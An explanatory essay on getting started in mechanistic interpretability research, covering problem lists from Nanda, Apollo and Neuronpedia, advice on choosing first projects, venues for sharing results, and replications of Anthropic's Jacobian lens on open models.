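In 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had finished several projects and had more ideas than it could pursue, so it published the rest as a list. The team said that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field but no longer reflected the research frontier. Its own list focuses on sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The team credited each idea to the person who suggested it and invited readers to get in touch.

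Many of the ideas on the Apollo team's list are hard to follow without help, so it matters that a newcomer has somebody to ask. One idea is to train an autoencoder with a penalty on how much its latents influence the output, instead of the usual penalty on how active they are. This makes sense only to a reader who already understands the usual penalty fairly well. Other ideas were requests for shared tools, including a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders and a website for tracing computations through transcoders. By the middle of 2025 both existed, as SAEBench and as the attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Neither was a beginner's project, and the list may or may not have influenced the people who built them, but the Apollo team had judged correctly what people needed.

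Unlike Nanda's list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, is meant to identify what the field as a whole should prioritize. Apollo Research assembled it from the views of 29 authors on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. It covers methods, applications, and social and philosophical questions. One of its open problems is that current ways of splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. That problem could occupy a research group for years, so a student would first have to pick out a small part of it. Having 29 authors makes the review less dependent on one person's taste than Nanda's list, but it's harder to know who believes what, since the review states that its views aren't necessarily those of any individual author.

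Neuronpedia's calls for contributions in 2026 are at the other extreme. When Lin introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, the post marked four tasks as an "Opportunity to Contribute". It asked for:

- a reliable test of the descriptions that people can't easily game
- NLAs for more models
- improvements to the training method
- a proper study of why NLAs can label the latents of sparse autoencoders

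Lin and Chanin wrote that such tasks don't necessarily take a lot of experience, but asked people not to paste a task into an AI system and send back its output. For the study of latents, they named a person who had already started on part of it, so volunteers could contact them before repeating the work.

A later post by Neuronpedia made a similar request for Jacobian lenses, which show concepts that a model seems to be using without writing them down. For example, if someone asks a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spiders". Each model needs its own lens. Neuronpedia had lenses for 36 models and wanted more, especially for larger models. Many people with only a laptop couldn't contribute those. The same post featured an NLA that contributor Andy Xu had trained for a small Qwen model. Neuronpedia's team found that it worked surprisingly well for simple concepts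 but couldn't reproduce more complex results, such as evidence that a model plans the lines of a poem.

Calls like these are easy to answer because the person asking wants the result and has somewhere to put it. They are also narrower than Nanda's problems, so someone who trains a lens for another model helps other researchers but gets less practice in choosing a question or interpreting an answer.

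### What a list can do

Nanda's list helped people get started. It gave them a question, a rough idea of its difficulty and some advice, and students were still using it more than two years later. Many of the problems extend Nanda's own research or use tools he built, such as Neuroscope and TransformerLens, so he had good reason to think a beginner could make progress on them. But newcomers got one researcher's view of what was worth studying, from a document he had little time to update.

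The tables were less successful at coordination. In November 2023 one researcher claimed a problem in the spreadsheet about training a single model on several kinds of arithmetic. Less than three months later, somebody else claimed the same problem in the Coda table. In April 2024 a third person claimed the sequence problem in the Coda table, where the only work described was the hackathon project, although the successor heads paper had been out for four months. Old claims also stayed in place. Kunvar made four of the nine unfinished claims within five days in the spring of 2023, and they were still there three years later. A newcomer could easily have thought those problems were taken.

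Repeating a project can be useful as practice and as a check on the first result, but people can only do this deliberately if they know the first result exists. A single table in which claims on problems expired after a few months would have avoided most of these difficulties, as long as somebody was willing to keep finding and adding new papers. Like the software libraries, a problem list needs a maintainer, and maintenance of this one seems to have mostly stopped while people were still relying on it.

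## How should a newcomer choose a first problem?

Nanda stopped recommending his 2022 list in 2024, and his later advice puts less weight on finding the right problem. He argues that a newcomer's first few projects are practice, so it hardly matters if somebody has already answered the question. David Bau, whose lab at Northeastern University runs a course on interpretability, wants students to examine a question carefully before they spend months on it. Their advice differs mostly because they are talking about projects of different lengths.

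### Nanda's three stages

As of September 2025, Nanda recommends that newcomers spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics. In that time they write a small transformer from scratch and learn a few methods well enough to code them. These methods include activation patching, the use of existing sparse autoencoders, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations.

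The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on mini-projects, which last one to five days each and which they should expect to throw away. After that, they work in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they review what happened and move to a different problem unless the current one is going very well.

The order in which to learn research skills depends on how quickly each one gets feedback. A researcher finds out within minutes whether some code runs, but may need months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. Someone who spends half a year on one problem gets a single lesson in choosing problems, while someone who does three-day projects for four weeks gets six or seven smaller ones.

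In the post series *My Research Process*, Nanda uses "research taste" to mean the judgment behind decisions with no obvious right answer, such as which problem to take on or which odd result to follow up. He compares acquiring it to training a neural network on very few examples. A mentor can supply more examples, so he suggests that students predict the mentor's advice before asking for it and then look into every difference. He also warns that people usually become confident in their ideas well before the ideas become good. A beginner's strong feeling that a problem is important is therefore weak evidence that it is, and it makes sense to take the first few problems from a mentor or a paper.

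Many of Nanda's suggested starter projects build on published work. For example, researchers found a single direction in a model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses a request, and a newcomer can look for one in a newer model using the same data. Another project is to make an attribution graph for Gemma 2B on Neuronpedia, form a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, and test it by changing the prompt. He advises against projects that need a lot of computing power, such as training cross-layer transcoders.

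The choice of problem matters more for longer projects. Nanda's method is to write down at least 20 ideas and sort them by gut feeling. For each of the best few, he asks what success would look like, what skills, data and computing the project needs, and how it differs from the closest earlier work. He also asks how surprising it would be to work on the idea for a month and find nothing interesting. That last question seems the most useful for a beginner, because the answer is often "not very", which is a good reason to look for a smaller experiment first.

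### Bau's five tests

Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question* adapts a checklist called FINER from a textbook on clinical research. According to FINER, a good question is feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant.

The most specific advice is about checking whether a problem is feasible. The student first checks that a leading commercial model shows the behavior reliably, then looks for the smallest open-weight model that also shows it. The student then spends a few hours probing and patching to look for "signs of life", meaning some visible internal structure related to the behavior. If nothing turns up, the tools or the hypothesis may be wrong, or current methods may be unable to explain the behavior. The "an" neuron team followed much the same process when it moved from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large.

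Students present a question to colleagues before they have any results, to find out whether it is interesting. To encourage novelty, Bau Lab rules out several popular topics, including circuits for sentiment and the way small transformers represent numbers. It suggests looking outside computer science, at how models represent legal precedent or biological mechanisms. According to Bau Lab (2026), each team in the spring course combines a PhD student from another field with graduate students in machine learning and a mentor from the lab. A lawyer on the team, for example, can warn the others early that a question about precedent might not matter to anyone who practices law.

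The ethical test is whether a method would mainly help people do harm. A method for locating the parts of a model that matter for safety, for example, could also help someone remove them. To judge relevance, the student asks what would change if the research fully answered the question.

Bau and Nanda differ most on novelty. Bau's students have a semester, a mentor and the goal of a conference paper, so repeating a known result would waste much of that. A known result is a big advantage for a beginner working alone, because it lets them tell when the experiment has gone wrong. It seems sensible to use Bau's feasibility test from the first day, since it takes only a few hours, and to worry about novelty once a project will take more than about two weeks.

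### The usual ways in

ARENA, a training program for technical AI safety research, publishes its exercises for anyone to use. In *New ARENA material* (2026), ARENA's founder Callum McDougall announced eight new exercise sets, each taking one or two days. In several, students repeat a published result with guidance. In the set on attribution graphs, students write the code from scratch before they use the circuit-tracer library.

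McDougall now leans toward using a language model to speed up the work and doing only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He thinks the exercises still have advantages over giving an AI system a paper and asking for code, because somebody has tested them and some contain deliberate failures. One includes a steering experiment that doesn't work, and the student has to find out why. But the exercises give no practice in choosing a question, because McDougall has already chosen it.

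ARENA's five-week London course is much harder to get into. The May and June 2026 course had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished it. One week covered interpretability. Over the whole course, participants' average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and they estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. These are self-ratings without a comparison group, so they are better evidence of confidence than of skill. One participant wrote that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

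Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which appear monthly except in summer, are a lower-effort way to practice. Each puzzle provides a small trained network and a starter notebook, and the solver has to work out the network's algorithm. One network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Such networks are still reasonable exercises, although Nanda no longer recommends doing research on them because he doubts that detailed findings about them carry over to real language models.

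Hackathons take a weekend. Nanda wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for one organized by Apart Research, an AI safety group, and promised participants only that they might do something useful. A hackathon teaches people to drop what isn't working and to finish something. It leaves little time for checking results, though a team can continue afterwards, as the "an" neuron team did.

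Extending a published paper is probably the best default for someone without a mentor, and it takes from a few days to several weeks. The paper supplies a question, a method and usually some data. Before extending the paper, newcomers can test their code by trying to reproduce the original result. The main risk is a dull extension in which the same method gives the same answer on another model.

Filling a gap in a shared tool offers a similar check. Someone who writes a TransformerLens adapter for an unsupported architecture can compare its outputs with those of the original HuggingFace model. The work takes patience with other people's code, but the newcomer learns how models differ and how to write software that others can use. A maintainer may also review the code, which helps someone without a supervisor. This kind of project gives less practice in forming and testing hypotheses. Calls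 for contributions vary more, since some are for software and others for research.

A mentor who suggests the problem can save a beginner the most time, but such mentors are scarce. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. About 32 would get places in a five-week online program, and about eight of those would go on to 12 weeks in person. There they would work in pairs, each meeting Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

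Applying to Nanda's program is a reasonable first project, even for people he turns down, because the application comes with a deadline, a time limit and a list of suggested problems. Nanda reports that all his recent scholars published a paper at a leading conference, and that five of the eight in an earlier group started with little experience in the field. But the program had already selected them by how well they did research, so their success doesn't show how much the supervision added.

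### Three candidates compared

Suppose a newcomer who has finished the basics is choosing among three problems, with a laptop, free cloud notebooks and no mentor. The first, a grade-A problem from 2022, is to find out whether the circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Small also exists in Stanford's family of language models. The other two, from Lin's call for contributions, are to build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for a new model and to design a test of NLA descriptions that is hard to game.

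| | Names circuit in the Stanford models | NLA for a new model | Test of NLA descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few days to two weeks | Several weeks | Two weeks for a trial, months for a benchmark |
| Computing | Laptop or free notebook | Rented processors | Free at first |
| Baseline | The known heads in GPT-2 Small | The 60% to 80% of variance that Anthropic's NLAs recover | A language model's guess from the prompt alone |
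| Value of a null result | Good, if the code works on GPT-2 Small | Poor, since the cause could be a bug or too little training | Good, if the test can recognize a correct description |
| Chance that someone else finishes first | High, and it may have happened already | Low for an unusual model | High, though several tests can be useful |

The time for the names circuit is Nanda's estimate for grade-A problems, and the other times are rough guesses.

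The names circuit is the easiest to start. Running Nanda's notebook on GPT-2 Small should reproduce his published numbers, so the newcomer knows at once whether the setup works. The next step is to load a Stanford model and repeat the patching. The newcomer has to compare what the heads do, not their numbers, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary and head 9 in one model has no special relation to head 9 in a separately trained model. It would be interesting if the Stanford model solved the task with different kinds of heads, but few researchers would be surprised if it used the same kinds, and Nanda now thinks that identifying another circuit isn't enough for a new contribution.

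Training an NLA takes a lot of memory, because a standard optimizer needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter. Even a pair of one-billion-parameter models would need about 32 gigabytes. Anthropic's free training library saves a lot of coding, and Andy Xu's NLA for a small Qwen model shows that a contributor can train one. But if the new NLA reconstructs activations badly, a beginner will have trouble finding out why. This project suits somebody who already has the hardware and wants engineering experience.

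The test is the most valuable of the three and the hardest to do well, though computing isn't the obstacle at first. According to Lin, Neuronpedia's free service allows 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. Running 500 prompts on each of the two supported models, with one request per prompt, would take a little over eight hours.

Deciding what to count is difficult. If the test only penalizes false claims, an NLA can score well by writing vague descriptions, so the test must also reward specific information. The NLA also has to do better than a language model that sees only the prompt, which can often predict what another model's activations represent. For example, an NLA that mentions Texas for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas may be reading the activations, but anyone who reads the prompt would think of Texas too. The newcomer needs cases where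 the obvious guess is wrong and independent evidence supports the right answer, and finding enough of them could take months.

For this newcomer, the best first project is the names circuit, with a two-week limit and no expectation of a paper. A small trial of the NLA test would be a good second project. If the trial finds even a few cases that distinguish reading the activations from guessing, the newcomer should then contact Neuronpedia's team and ask who else is working on the test. With a good mentor, it could be worth starting with the test, because the mentor would probably notice a flawed design in the first week.

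### How first projects go wrong

Newcomers often make the mistake of reading for months before running any experiments, which Nanda sees especially in people with academic backgrounds. When experiments are quick, he suggests making a new graph every few minutes and trying another approach after two hours without learning anything. Newcomers can also make the opposite mistake of switching problems so often that they never learn how to get unstuck.

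A project without a baseline can seem successful for a long time. Nanda gives the example of a method for removing knowledge from a model, supposedly by finding a meaningful direction in the activations. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because adding any sufficiently large vector broke the model. A beginner who reports a score without knowing what a simpler method would have scored may have the same problem. For instance, someone who uses a direction to steer a model should check whether a sentence in the prompt would work better.

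Another mistake is to state a result from a toy model as if it were true in general. This mistake is easy to spot when a paper's title refers to "language models" but its experiments use only one model. Bau Lab warns that reviewers will question a circuit that exists only in Pythia-70M. The researcher can test a second model or, more quickly, narrow the claim.

Cherry-picking is harder to notice in one's own work, because researchers tend to save the clearest examples as they go. If they can't say how many others they looked at, the saved examples are poor evidence. Nanda recommends including some randomly selected examples in every write-up. *My Research Process* also tells researchers to assume that many of their insights will be false, and he thinks exciting results deserve the most suspicion.

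### How newcomers actually choose

There seems to be no survey of how people choose their first problem. The spreadsheet for the 2022 list includes only people who chose to fill it in. *How did you get started in mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post asking for people's stories, starts from the impression that there is no agreed route.

Other evidence addresses related questions. *A Model of Research Skill* draws on the opinions of people who succeeded, through interviews with Nanda and other researchers about what an able newcomer would probably get wrong without noticing. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* examines whether applicants can predict which mentors will want them, which has more to do with choosing a supervisor than choosing a problem. ARENA's surveys measure participants' confidence and career plans.

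Nearly all of this evidence leaves out people who tried a project alone and gave up. Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers by 2025, but most beginners haven't been selected as his mentees were and don't get weekly help. His timetable may therefore be too optimistic for them. His application files may contain better evidence, because every applicant had to choose a problem and write up what happened.

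## Where are results shared, and what does each place check?

A newcomer can share a finished project with other researchers within minutes, or spend months getting it into a conference. The fastest routes have no reviewers, and reviewers on the slower routes look for very different things depending on the venue.

The "an" neuron team posted its write-up on LessWrong, whose sister site, the Alignment Forum, is for research on AI alignment. HuggingFace hosts trained models for download. arXiv is a free server for preprints, which are papers shared before or without peer review. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and BlackboxNLP, an older meeting on the inner workings of language models, are regular workshops that also take this kind of work. The workshop times below follow the 2026 schedules, and the other times are rough estimates.

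| Route | Time until public | Who reads it first | Who reads it afterwards | What they check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Seconds | Nobody | Members of the server | Nothing |
| Forum post | A day or so | Anyone the author asks | Forum readers and people searching the web | Nothing about the result |
| Notebook or code repository | Minutes | Nobody, or a maintainer if it joins a shared library | People who want to rerun or reuse it | Nothing, or whether it works with the library |
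| Weights on HuggingFace | Minutes | Nobody | People who need that model or autoencoder | Nothing about quality |
| Neuronpedia link | Seconds | Nobody | Anyone who gets the link | Nothing, though the site computes the numbers itself |
| arXiv preprint | Days, sometimes weeks | Volunteer moderators | Researchers who follow the subject | Topic, form and scholarly interest |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | 5 weeks to a decision, 9 to the event | Volunteer reviewers | Several hundred attendees | Whether the paper furthers the field |
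| BlackboxNLP paper | Under 8 weeks to a decision, about 15 to the event | Reviewers who don't see the authors' names | Attendees and readers of the proceedings | Whether the work is original and complete |
| Main conference or journal | Several months or more | Reviewers and an editor or chair | The widest academic audience | Soundness, novelty and importance |

### Chats, posts and files

Michael J. Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, wrote a program that uses a technique from systems biology to search attribution graphs for recurring patterns of connections. Kenney announced it on Slack with links to a blog post and the code. Chat messages soon disappear under newer ones, but Lin and colleagues then featured the program on Neuronpedia's blog in April 2026, where people who had missed the announcement could still find it.

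A forum post takes longer to write, but the comments stay attached to it. After Bloom released the autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, a reader found a mistake in the training code in less than a day, faster than journal review would have been. The reader could find it only because the code was public, since a description of the method would not have shown the wrong line.

Trained weights need some explanation to be useful. Someone who shares a sparse autoencoder has to say which model and hook point it was trained on, and whether TransformerLens had processed the model's weights. An autoencoder trained on centered activations can give wrong results on uncentered ones, with no error message.

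Neuronpedia links avoid part of this problem because the site runs the model itself. Hanna and colleagues explain that a link to an attribution graph contains the whole circuit a user has built from it, including how they grouped and named the nodes. But nobody has checked that the names fit, and some of the site's own material is provisional. Neuronpedia released a viewer for an OpenAI model of Python code with a warning that the work hadn't been fully validated.

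### The new limits on preprints

arXiv hosts preprints, which look like published papers and are easy to cite. Its volunteer moderators judge whether a submission is original, properly prepared and of interest to researchers, but they don't check that its results are correct. They can turn down course projects and research proposals, which is awkward in a field where many people's first result comes from a course.

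People submitting to a subject category for the first time may also need an endorsement from an established author there. The endorser confirms that the paper suits the category but doesn't have to verify the findings. Until January 2026, an academic email address was enough without an endorsement, according to Gault (2026). Volunteers without such an address already needed an endorser, so the change probably affects students most.

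On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limits a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle authors who use advanced AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many low-quality papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks.

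The limit didn't reduce the total at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. But October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, while doubling in two years takes an average of nearly 3% a month. One month is too little to tell whether the limit slowed the growth. Co-authors can also easily get around the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies to whoever submits the paper and not to all its authors (telescoper, 2026).

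Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle because, in her view, arXiv now lets its volunteer moderators' time limit how much science enters the record, even though AI tools have made it possible to do good work much faster. She adds that rejected submissions count toward the limit of two.

Few volunteers write more than two interpretability papers in a month, so the limit will rarely stop them. Delays and endorsements are likely to matter more. arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" may also matter more, since it could describe an honest null result or a test of a known circuit on one more model. Computer scientists also can't post a survey or position paper there unless it has already passed peer review. These obstacles make a forum post more attractive for small results.

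### What workshops and conferences add

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has taken place at the large machine-learning conferences ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. Over 600 people attended the NeurIPS meeting, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The schedule in the workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) set a submission deadline of May 8 and a decision date of June 12, four weeks before the event.

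The workshop is non-archival, meaning that its papers don't count as formally published. It takes unpublished work at any stage and papers that NeurIPS is still reviewing. A volunteer can therefore get an expert opinion within five weeks and still submit the paper to a conference.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) set a deliberately broad standard for its NeurIPS meeting. It welcomed any paper that argued convincingly that it furthered the field, and accepted short papers of up to four pages. The workshop later asked people who had written a paper on mechanistic interpretability to volunteer as reviewers. Such reviewers should recognize a badly chosen corrupted prompt, which a general machine-learning reviewer might miss. But they have little time, and authors can't always respond to workshop reviews. Actionable Interpretability, a different workshop at ICML 2025, told authors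 that there would be no rebuttal phase, so they couldn't correct a reviewer's misunderstanding before the decision.

BlackboxNLP is more formal. Its 2026 meeting, the ninth, took full papers of up to eight pages and published the accepted ones in its proceedings, after which authors couldn't publish them elsewhere. People with work in progress could send a two-page abstract instead. It also introduced a track for papers of up to six pages that repeat established interpretability results with better statistics or on new models. The organizers say such work is usually hard to publish.

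Peer review doesn't settle whether a result is right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two papers that passed review, in 2023 and 2024, but gave contradictory explanations of how small networks learn group operations, a class of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. In 2025, a third paper found that each explanation was partly correct and that the two couldn't be compared directly because of the experimental methods used. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, so they can easily miss a conflict like this.

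### From release to reviewed paper

The same work can be shared through one route and then another, as the circuit-tracer library was. Its developers released the code around the end of May 2025, and anyone could use it through Neuronpedia. The reviewed paper appeared in the BlackboxNLP proceedings on November 9, more than five months later.

The paper mostly added explanation: how the library calculates the connections, how it compares with earlier software, and two case studies. It also describes a new option in the software, running models through nnsight, for users whose model isn't in TransformerLens. The paper acknowledges that EleutherAI had meanwhile released its own open implementation of the same method. That implementation largely duplicates the library, but it is at least useful for checking it.

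People used circuit-tracer thousands of times before its formal review. Users were in a good position to find bugs, while reviewers could ask whether the method did what the paper claimed. The project came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program rather than from volunteers, and Anthropic announced the release. A volunteer's library could go through the same steps but would be unlikely to find so many users so quickly.

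Redwood Research also published in both places, posting lessons from the names experiment on LessWrong in 2022 and presenting the paper at the conference ICLR in 2023. One comment on the post describes a further test of the circuit that isn't in the conference paper. The test used causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Lan and colleagues recount that the circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, less than the paper's own measure had suggested. The commenter wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers.

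### How results get lost

Lan and colleagues argue that much of the field's knowledge about its own papers is "buried, scattered". Replies get lost in a Discord server's history, and the owners of a server or an account can delete everything. People who follow the right researchers hear that an experiment failed, but newcomers don't, so they try it again.

They cite a 2025 discussion on X about a paper that had trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. This control is important because finding readable latents in an untrained network casts doubt on what readable latents prove. Samuel Marks, another researcher, replied that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". A newcomer searching only for papers could easily have missed some of the earlier attempts, though the reply doesn't show that each team was unaware of the others.

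Neuronpedia opened Interpretability Explorer, a map of topics, to the public on April 21, 2026, to help people follow research. Lin and colleagues say that people often ask which tools are new, what has extended circuit tracing and whether a given paper has been replicated. They also say there is far more to keep track of now that a few dollars and a good prompt can be enough to produce a research tool. Visitors can add links to papers, notebooks, datasets, blog posts or videos under a topic, and each topic has its own shareable link.

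When Lin and colleagues launched Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, they said the map was still in its "seeding phase" and that their editors were filling it in. In early December it was still a beta, with a request for contributions. The page lists recent additions but no total, so it's unclear how much of the field it covers, and a visitor who finds no replication of a paper can't conclude that none exists. The tables for Nanda's 2022 problems had the same weakness. A listing also doesn't mean that anyone has tested the work.

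Lan and colleagues propose a site where researchers would attach criticism, failed experiments and partial results to specific claims. They say that they haven't yet gathered any users, and that checking a small part of someone else's paper takes time and earns little prestige. They hope that public profiles listing people's reviews would help, but this is untested.

### Is informal publishing good enough?

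Posts and notebooks are most useful for sharing results that would never become papers. If a student spends a week looking for a circuit and finds nothing, a short post with the code can save the next student from repeating the search. Conferences rarely accept such results, and other people might repeat the experiment during the review. Anyone can also comment, so a reader who knows about one detail can correct it without having to judge the whole work.

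But nobody has to comment on a post, so a newcomer can't tell whether one without replies is correct or just wasn't read closely. In peer review, somebody is at least asked to look for problems.

Academic papers can cite forum posts, so weak citation is a smaller objection to posting there than it may seem. The paper by Lan and colleagues, which passed review at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, cites at least seven posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. However, an author can edit or delete a post after others have cited it, and researchers who don't read the forums may never learn that it exists.

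More seriously, posts by well-known researchers probably get more attention. A post displays its author's name, and well-known researchers have followers who will read and criticize whatever they publish. Lan and colleagues add that leading experts' studies already get rigorous internal checks, which other researchers lack. Researchers without those checks may therefore get the least outside criticism, even though they need it most. It isn't clear how strong this effect is on LessWrong. Double-blind review partly remedies it, because reviewers have to read an unknown student's paper and don't know who wrote it.

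For most newcomers it makes sense to post the result with its code as soon as it is ready, fix the problems readers find, and then send a short version to a non-archival workshop. If the workshop accepts it, linking the post and the paper to each other lets readers of either find the comments.

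## How are results repeated and tested by others?

A person who claims to have replicated an interpretability result may have run the original code again, rebuilt the method from its description, or tried the claim on another model. A failure means something different in each case:

| Check | What a success shows | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same code on the same model | The published numbers come from the published code | Missing files, changed software, chance variation between runs, or a wrong number in the paper |
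| Rebuild the method from its description | The result doesn't depend on one team's code | A mistake in either version, or a step that the paper left out |
| Try the claim on another model | The claim is true of more than one model | The claim is true only of the first model, or the test doesn't suit the second |

Outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a closed model. They have to use a different model, and often rewrite the code as well, so if a replication fails, they may not know which change caused the failure. This problem affects most tests of the Jacobian lens, a method that Anthropic released in 2026.

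### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed the lens to find concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. Unlike the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activation $h_\ell$ as it stands, the Jacobian lens first converts it into the last layer's terms:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

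The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a tiny change in each number of the middle layer's stream at token $t$ affects each number of the last layer's stream at token $t'$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over about 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and over every pair of tokens in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or comes later. The averaging is meant to keep the model's general tendency to say a word and cancel out how one text happens to use it. $W_U$ and norm are the model's own unembedding and final rescaling.

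Suppose a stream had only two numbers, and a middle layer stored "spider" as (1, 0), while the last layer needed (0, 1) to output the word. The logit lens would give "spider" a score of 0. If the layers in between swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens corrects for it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is now 1. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens.

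Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six sets of prompts, each requiring a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red" from successive layers, while the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" from the earlier ones. The Jacobian lens found the hidden concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though its lead was modest on two. The researchers also make the bigger claim that these concepts form a shared workspace, which the model uses for flexible reasoning but not for routine tasks such as writing fluently.

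### Rebuilding it on open models

Anthropic gave several outside experts an early draft of its global workspace paper and published their responses. Nanda's response is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. He and two researchers he was mentoring, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used 25 texts to build a Jacobian lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B.

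Nanda concluded that the core claims replicated, but the detailed results are mixed. His team had to write new prompts for the six tests to suit what Qwen can do. The multilingual and typo tests worked. Nanda also counted the word-association test as a success, despite low scores, because relevant words ranked much higher than others. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the team made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model.

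The sixth test used questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" If the model first works out "France" and then "Paris", swapping "France" for another country in the middle layers should change the answer. It did, but swapping "Paris" directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the directions for France and Paris are closely related, in which case the model may not need two steps. The Qwen results support the claim that the lens can find unspoken concepts in a second model, but they provide much weaker evidence about multi-step reasoning. Nanda's confidence in the multi-step claim comes mostly from Anthropic's own experiments.

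Anthropic chose its reviewers, and Nanda used to work there, but he now works for a competitor and his review lists the tests that failed. The review also reports a new finding that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's readouts on ambiguous sentences. When the team steered Qwen away from these tokens, it more often missed puns such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Nanda calls this result preliminary because steering may simply damage the model.

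A hobby project, *JLence*, rebuilt the method from a description and tested it on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced five of six findings. It did not reproduce selectivity, the claim that the workspace matters for reasoning but not for routine tasks. In the original experiment, as Dehaene and colleagues describe it, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then answered that the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. In the rebuilt version, the models also switched to writing in French.

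Removing the workspace directions from the largest model reduced its multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing an equal number of random directions reduced it by 31.8%. *JLence* attributes this failure to find a selective effect to the use of smaller models and a simpler way of choosing which directions to remove. Either explanation could be right, but until somebody tests them separately, the evidence for selectivity comes from Anthropic's closed models.

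Neuronpedia used Anthropic's own library to fit lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. This tests whether the library gives sensible readouts on other models, but a mistake in the library could affect all the lenses. Neuronpedia also noticed that swaps in smaller models easily went too far unless the user changed fewer layers.

Shared lenses save later researchers work, but they still need checking. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of how AI agents give in to a majority, used Neuronpedia's lenses for Qwen and Llama. The Gemma lens came from the base model, before instruction training, so the study fitted its own on the version it was examining. It first confirmed that its code matched the reference code to within $10^{-8}$ on a shared model, which is a simple way to rule out a coding error before switching models.

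### A failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner with an old Intel Mac tried the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 and published the failure on LessWrong. Using 60 new prompts, the beginner recorded how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens each ranked the model's final predicted token at each layer. The Jacobian lens did worse on all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and on 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, and it did better on the remaining layer by only one rank. In early layers of GPT-2 Small, the predicted token typically ranked in the thousands with the Jacobian lens, but never below about 43rd with the logit lens.

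The code was probably correct, because it gave exactly the logit lens's output when the identity matrix replaced $J$, and the calculated Jacobian matched the effect of small changes to the real network. The beginner also rejected a result that looked like a success. When the beginner set all but the largest 1% of the numbers in $J$ to zero, the Jacobian lens did better on seven layers, but only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and the top guesses were filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens like these can score well without giving any information about the prompt.

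The best defense of the paper is that the beginner tested how well the Jacobian lens predicts the next token, which isn't its purpose. Gurnee and colleagues report that on Sonnet 4.5, too, the lens predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens through most of the network. They don't regard this as a defect, because the lens is meant to find concepts that the model is using on the way to its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, draws the same distinction between the two lenses.

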